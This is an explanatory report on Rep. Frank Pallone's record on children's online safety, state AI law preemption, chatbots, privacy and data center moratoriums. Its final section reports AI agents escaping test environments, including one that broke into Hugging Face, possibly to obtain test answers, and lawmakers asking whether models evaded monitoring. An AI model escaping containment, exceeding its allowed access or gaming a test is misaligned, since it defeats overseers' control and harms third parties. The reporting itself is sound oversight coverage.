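Guthrie and Pallone negotiated over children's safety for several months in late 2025 and early 2026, but the talks failed. Guthrie went ahead with the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined a dozen bills on social media, gaming and related subjects. The best known was a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which requires platforms to protect minors from certain harms.

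Pallone opposed the package at the markup on March 5, 2026. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), he objected to its preemption of state laws. He said Republicans had abandoned an earlier version that left states more room to pass stronger laws, and that the new language could block lawsuits against companies such as Meta and Roblox. He also warned that giving parents complete control over teenagers' accounts could endanger teenagers in abusive homes. He complained that the package left out his Don't Sell Kids Data Act, which would have banned data brokers from selling information about children.

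His other main objection was to the knowledge standard, the test for whether a platform knew that a user was a minor. The March bill required actual knowledge or "willful disregard". If a user claimed to be 19 but posted about middle school every day, the government would probably have to prove willful disregard by showing that the company believed the user was likely to be a child and deliberately avoided finding out. Under the stricter "should have known" test, the government would only have to show that a reasonably careful company would have realized. Pallone called the weaker willful disregard test a "giant loophole".

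Republicans argued that they had tried to reach an agreement and that children should not have to wait for one. "The absence of bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction," Guthrie said, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). Bilirakis said the bill would limit addictive design features, restrict the use of minors' locations and turn off recommendation algorithms by default. Democrats spent several hours offering amendments on preemption and the knowledge standard, but the amendments failed. The committee approved the bill 28–24, with no Democrats voting for it.

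Guthrie pulled a children's privacy bill known as COPPA 2.0 from the markup because staff from both parties were making "substantial progress" on it, according to LaCasse in *US Energy and Commerce Committee advances KIDS Act to full House vote*. On June 22, Guthrie and Pallone announced a deal on the whole package.

Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, compared the March and June texts. The June version let states keep and pass stronger protections for children. It applied the "should have known" test to KOSA and several other parts. It also added COPPA 2.0, which extends children's privacy protections to teenagers and bans advertising aimed at them individually. Pallone got most of what he asked for on his two main objections.

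The bill did not include everything Pallone wanted. Data brokers would have to register with the FTC and pay a yearly fee, but they could keep selling children's data. The willful disregard test also still applies to the broker rules, so the part of the bill closest to his own proposal kept the loophole he had criticized in March. In his House floor speech, he called registration a "crucial first step" toward ending the sales.

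The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, in this case 256 votes. Guthrie therefore needed many Democratic votes, which probably gave Pallone more bargaining power in June than he had in committee, where Republicans could win without Democratic votes.

The deal did not satisfy KOSA's Senate sponsors, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Their version includes a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms when designing features. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. Both lists cover severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation,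 drugs and gambling, and financial deception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Only the Senate's includes eating disorders, suicidal behavior, and depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use.

Pallone answered that the House bill is "a floor, not the ceiling", that states could enact a duty of care themselves, and that existing lawsuits against platforms could continue. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that companies would use the bill as a shield in court. The bill's text mostly supports Pallone. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) notes that the bill expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, and state laws that give minors greater protection. But it would still override state laws that conflict with it, and companies could argue in court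 about what counts as a conflict.

Free speech groups object to both bills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the "should have known" test, which Pallone had pushed for, would lead platforms to check every user's age with identity documents or face scans. One part of the House bill requires certain pornography websites to verify ages, but the bill's version of KOSA and the Senate's both state that they do not require age verification. A company that may be liable for failing to recognize a child still has a reason to check ages, which is a drawback of the stricter test.

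The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5, as Hagen reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Blumenthal later asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In the House, a subcommittee took up the RESET Act on September 1. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wrote the bill to ban social media accounts for children under 16, but an amendment replaced the ban with a rule that platforms must get parental consent before processing those children's data. Pallone said the amended text "directly contradicts" the KIDS Act.

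Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that members of both chambers regarded the duty of care as a red line. No public report by December 5 indicated a compromise. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027, will expire, and the next Energy and Commerce chair will decide which version the committee starts from.

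## Public statements on AI, state laws and data centers

Pallone has discussed AI publicly mostly in opening statements at committee hearings and in a few interviews. The opening statements show the position he wants on the record, but they are a poor guide to what he would accept in private. For example, he attacked the KIDS Act at its markup in March 2026 but had agreed to a version of it by June.

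### The state AI law moratorium

In May 2025, committee Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws into their part of a budget reconciliation bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans would not have needed Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits reconciliation to spending and revenue. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee that the moratorium might break that rule, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*.

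At the markup, which began on May 13 and lasted 26 hours, Pallone offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". He said Republicans had refused to move a bipartisan privacy bill in 2024 because the industry asked them not to, and now wanted to leave states "powerless" against threats from AI. The amendment failed 24–29. Democrats held 24 seats, so the vote was probably along party lines.

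The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22. By then the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems and automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Republicans had added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, partly to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Jay Obernolte said states could also keep using general consumer protection laws against fraud and deception if those laws did not target AI. A state could probably still have sued a company for lying about its chatbot, but it could not have enforced a civil law requiring the company to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot.

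Supporters wanted a single national standard, though Guthrie acknowledged at the markup that Congress did not have one yet. He said the idea for the moratorium came from Obernolte and other members of the House AI task force. Obernolte denied that it favored Big Tech and said it would help small companies succeed, presumably because they are the least able to follow different rules in every state. He also argued that state legislators feel "creative ownership" of the laws they write and then resist a federal one, as they had on privacy. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own, and asked for a "time out" while Congress worked on the subject.

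Obernolte had a point about state resistance, which Pallone had seen himself when California's objections helped stop the ADPPA. But a ten-year moratorium would also have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, because companies already protected from state laws would have had less reason to accept a federal one. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the committee, similarly argued at the markup that Congress had not enacted any of the task force's proposals and that a moratorium would guarantee more inaction.

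The bill was in the Senate when the communications subcommittee held a hearing on AI on June 4, 2025. At the hearing, Pallone called the moratorium "a giant gift to Big Tech", a phrase Jan Schakowsky had used in May. He listed the kinds of laws it would stop states from enforcing: requirements to disclose the use of AI, limits on deepfakes in elections, and protections for people when companies use AI in health care, education, housing and employment. He said Republicans had "absolutely no national bill ready to go" to replace these laws. He asked for strong federal legislation instead.

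Much of that statement was about getting more people to use AI. Pallone urged the Trump administration to let a $42 billion broadband program go ahead, defended grants for teaching older people and veterans digital skills, and said AI could help communications networks recover from natural disasters.

Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment to remove it, had said in May that until Congress passed a preemptive law, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things". Her position was close to Pallone's but mattered more to the outcome, because Republicans controlled both chambers and House Democrats had failed to remove the moratorium.

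### Chatbots and biosecurity

On November 18, 2025, the committee held a hearing on AI chatbots. Pallone began with their benefits, such as summarizing information and helping people at work. He then said there were several well-documented cases of people in a mental health crisis who killed themselves soon after long conversations with a chatbot, and that published transcripts suggested the chatbots may have enabled or encouraged them. He also cited reports of chatbots making eating disorders worse and engaging with minors in sexually explicit ways.

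Companies had described these as unintended harms that they were working to fix. Pallone answered that with so many users, even a small number of tragic outcomes has an enormous impact. He cited an outdated figure of more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI's chief executive had put the number at over 800 million the month before, which strengthens Pallone's point.

His other concerns were privacy and transparency. He said that many people believe their chatbot conversations are private, but that companies save them and may use them to train AI or share them with undisclosed third parties. He also said companies disclose so little that researchers and policymakers have trouble studying the harms or supposed benefits. He asked for better research and more oversight but did not propose a specific rule for chatbots.

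Republican leaders had said they might try again to block state AI laws. Pallone said there was no reason to do so "when Congress has not yet passed a similar law". His position leaves room for preemption once a federal law exists, but does not specify how strong that law would have to be.

At a hearing a month later, on December 17, Pallone said he had "very real concerns" about AI helping someone make a biological weapon, but he complained that Republicans were holding a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" during a measles outbreak. Most of his statement criticized the administration's health policies, including its cuts to research on viruses and its statements about vaccines. He argued that pandemic preparedness is central to dealing with biological threats whether or not AI helped create them. That is a reasonable point about response, but it does not address how to stop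 an AI system from giving dangerous help.

He also criticized an executive order from the week before, in which President Trump threatened to sue states with AI laws and withhold federal funds from them. Pallone called the order illegal and said it would increase the risks from AI, including biological risks.

### Whether his position on preemption is consistent

Pallone's support for the ADPPA and his opposition to the moratorium are consistent with the test he set in November. The ADPPA would have replaced the state privacy laws it overrode with federal rules, while the moratorium would have offered no replacement.

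At the June 3, 2026, hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Pallone set a harder test, arguing that a federal privacy law "must exceed the strongest protections of any state" (Pallone, 2026, *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act*). He said the ADPPA and the American Privacy Rights Act had both recognized this. The ADPPA's supporters and Nancy Pelosi had disagreed mainly over whether it met that test. Pallone also credited both bills with holding companies accountable for their algorithms, though a later version of the American Privacy Rights Act dropped those rules.

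Pallone said the SECURE Data Act would leave states "forever barred" from dealing with new privacy harms from technologies such as AI. That warning is harder to reconcile with his own bill, the ADPPA. California's leaders had made much the same complaint about it in 2022. The ADPPA would have left states more room than the SECURE Data Act, but it would still have stopped them from strengthening their comprehensive privacy laws as technology changed.

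Pallone seems to treat preemption as something to trade, and he now asks for more in return. The KIDS Act deal, announced less than three weeks after the June hearing, let states pass stronger protections for children, which is close to what California had wanted from the ADPPA. One likely reason he asks for more is that many more states have comprehensive privacy laws than in 2022, so federal preemption would override more of them.

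### The Great American AI Act draft

The day after the privacy hearing, six House members, three from each party, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the group, and Pallone was not part of it. The draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development drew immediate criticism.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office described safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal standards would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce those standards. The draft's text does not distinguish between preempted and federalized laws.

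Large developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to cover risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

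Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws.

The Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in a subheading that a "leading House Democrat" had undercut the plan. This was evidently Ted Lieu of California, whom the article pictures and quotes. Lieu is a co-chair of the commission and vice chair of the Democratic caucus. In *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026) wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity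 of the moment". Lieu later said that the commission spoke only for itself, not for party leaders or the caucus.

Only Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer issued that statement, although Pallone belongs to the commission's leadership. He and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, are ex officio co-chairs, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). Pallone has no known public response of his own to the draft.

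Pallone's earlier tests do not settle how he would respond to the draft. It includes federal rules, so it avoids his main objection to the 2025 moratorium. But its preemption is broader than those rules, so he could fairly object that Congress had not passed a "similar law" for smaller developers. He might also accept a temporary ban in return for stronger safety duties, as he made a trade on privacy in 2022.

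### The data center moratorium

At an April 2026 hearing on AI and the power grid, Pallone said he found it hard to trust Republican proposals to fix problems he blamed on Republicans (Pallone, 2026, *Pallone Opening Statement at Energy Legislative Hearing*). On June 24, as the Energy subcommittee prepared to vote on eight bills, most of them about data centers, he called for a national moratorium on AI data centers until Congress found a way to protect air, water and power bills. In *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, Siegel (2026) described him as the most powerful congressional Democrat with jurisdiction over energy and the environment to support the idea.

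The first of Pallone's three main reasons was cost. He said electricity prices were 18 percent higher than when Trump took office, and that customers of the mid-Atlantic grid, including New Jersey families, had paid over $9 billion the year before for electricity that data centers needed. The $9 billion is better evidence for his case because it concerns data centers directly, while many things affect the national price. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, denies that its members are to blame for the price increase.

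The second reason was pollution. Pallone cited diesel generators, noise and light, as well as data centers that had been approved without any study of their water use. He also objected that the Environmental Protection Agency was trying to speed up approval of new chemicals for data centers, including PFAS, which persist in the environment.

The third was local opposition. Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, all in his district, had sought moratoriums of their own, and New Brunswick had stopped a planned data center. Committee Republicans were investigating whether China was behind public opposition to data centers. Pallone replied that his constituents were "real people, with real worries". His weak result in that month's primary gave him good reason to listen to them, though he did not link his reply to the result.

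The same day, the subcommittee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by voice vote. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored it. The bill would make states consider a standard under which data centers and other large customers pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission lines they need. State regulators could still reject the standard (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, 2026). Google and Microsoft supported the bill, while Greenpeace and other environmental groups opposed it. Pallone called the day's bills a useful first step but "not nearly enough". The full committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act unanimously in July.

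The moratorium had much less support. Guthrie's spokesperson said it was "not the answer" and could slow American innovation in the competition with China. Castor, the senior Democrat on the Energy subcommittee, said she understood the pressure Pallone faced from local governments but did not think Congress could "just stop everything now". Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced a moratorium bill in the House that week, said Pallone's call for one had surprised and encouraged her.

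In an interview the next month, Pallone told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that as chair he would first pursue "federal guardrails": pollution rules, standards for where companies can build, and protections for electricity customers. If Congress could not agree on those, he said, a moratorium was a real possibility. New York had just become the first state to pause permits for new data centers while it worked out its rules. Pallone said his approach and New York's were "kind of both saying the same thing", but New York's stops new permits at once, whereas his would let construction continue while Congress negotiates.

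Party leaders did not support a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not articulated that position "at this moment" and had not discussed it with Pallone. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers." Pallone dismissed the suggestion that he was out of step, saying everyone was concerned about the issue.

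The moratorium is a fairly weak threat for now. A few Democrats on the committee could defeat it by voting no, and Castor has already said she opposes it. Trump, who strongly supports AI development, would also have to sign the bill. Pallone has more leverage over bills that technology companies want, since a chair can leave them off the agenda.

Pallone has also been preparing for a narrower bill. Over about four months, his staff met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their projects' energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. He called fixing the data center problem "a top priority of mine".

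### Frontier models and AI agents

Pallone has said much less about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. His prepared statements on state laws, chatbots, biosecurity, privacy and data centers between June 2025 and June 2026 do not discuss it. The main catastrophic risk they mention is biological weapons. They were for hearings on particular subjects, so the omission does not show that he considers the risk of losing control small.

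In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. In the main OpenAI case, an agent working on a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face, which might have held the answers, and spent more than four days on the internet. Twenty-nine House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California, wrote to OpenAI on August 10. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked for the incident's logs and answers to 23 questions, including whether the models had evaded monitoring. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that lawmakers also wrote to Anthropic and called for congressional hearings.

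Pallone did not sign the OpenAI letter, although Matsui and Nanette Barragán, both members of his committee, did. This is weak evidence of his views, since committee leaders often prefer to send their own letters or negotiate with companies through staff.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan took from their larger draft, would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Like other pending bills, it expires in January. Lieu's commission planned to give Jeffries its own AI framework by the end of 2026. If Pallone becomes chair, he will decide whether the committee takes up either plan. He could also schedule the hearings the 29 members requested and subpoena the logs if OpenAI has not released them.
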